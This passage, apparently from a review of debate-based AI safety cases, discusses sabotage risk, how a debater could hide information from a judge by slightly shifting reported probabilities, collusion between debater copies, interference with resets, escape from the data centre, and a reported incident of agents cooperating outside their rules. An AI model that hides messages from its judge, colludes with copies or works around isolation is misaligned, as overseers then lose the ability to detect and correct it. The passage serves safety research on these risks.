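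Bad actions could also accumulate if separate runs could coordinate, so developers reset the data centre after each run. The calculation would require reliable figures for the error rate and for the number of bad actions needed for sabotage. The error rate figure depends on the earlier claims. The number of bad actions would come from threat modelling, in which experts work out how an attack could succeed, and it may change as continued training makes the agent more capable.

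In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for sabotage by four leading current models working as coding assistants on safety research and found no confirmed cases. This is evidence against sabotage by those models, but it provides little evidence about more capable models trained by debate.

Correct answers may not be enough to prevent harm either. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and acknowledge that a paper could be true but subtly misleading. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows how a debater could exploit this definition. In doubly-efficient debate, the debater reports a long series of probabilities, and the judge has to tolerate small inaccuracies. The debater can shift each number slightly to convey information about something unrelated to the question, with almost no effect on its chance of winning.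 The total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes looking for small deviations that persist over several rounds, which creates more work for the judge.

#### How strong the argument is

Buhl and colleagues say the argument isn't strong with current techniques. It also applies only where individual mistakes do little damage, because retraining the agent after a catastrophic mistake would come too late. For cases where a single mistake could be catastrophic, they suggest debating several candidate actions before the agent carries one out, but they are not confident this would be enough.

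*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying a system after it has been developed, whereas established safety engineering considers hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism is only partly fair to Buhl and colleagues, who choose the deployment setting before training begins and continue training during use. But sabotage through research papers is the only danger they work out in detail. Malicious code and the agent's escape from the data centre would each need a separate argument.

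### Whether the debaters really compete

Every step so far has relied on agents not colluding. This should be a separate assumption because debaters are often copies of one model. They may have the same goals, and they can predict each other's behavior fairly well.

In principle, the zero-sum reward discourages collusion. If two debaters agree to hide a flaw, either can win by revealing it, and training will reinforce whichever one does. The agreement can last only if neither debater tries to break it, so lasting collusion would be a form of exploration hacking by both debaters. When a model debates a copy of itself, collusion wouldn't show up in the average reward, because one copy gains what the other loses whether they compete or collude.

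Buhl and colleagues describe several forms this danger could take. The model that imitates human judges could misrepresent them to help the debaters. The agent in the data centre could coordinate with a second copy that advises the company's researchers. Agents could interfere with the resets between runs. Copies might coordinate even if the runs are isolated, because each one could work out what the others will do and act accordingly without communicating.

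There is little direct evidence on whether debaters collude. Engels and colleagues left collusion outside the scope of their study. Carro and colleagues required their debaters to keep to distinct lines of argument, fearing that two models trained to be truthful would otherwise converge on the same position. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* found debaters repeating each other's arguments almost word for word instead of checking them. Either behaviour would deprive a judge of the benefit of an opponent, although neither involves a plan to deceive.

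METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that hundreds of OpenAI agents cooperated outside their rules in July 2026. This bears on the assumption because it shows that agents can cooperate even when their developers meant to keep them isolated. The incident doesn't test debate, because the agents shared goals and no judge rewarded them for exposing one another.

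Giving up on competition wouldn't solve the problem, because cooperating agents have less reason to expose each other's dishonesty, so a supervisor would have to trust them more. Cooperation is still attractive for training because, according to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, cooperating agents can sometimes teach a learner better than opposed ones. Debaters from different developers might find it harder to collude than copies of the same model would, although models from different developers still share many errors. A useful experiment would give two debaters a shared reason to deceive the judge, on questions with known answers, and test whether the zero-sum reward stops them from cooperating.
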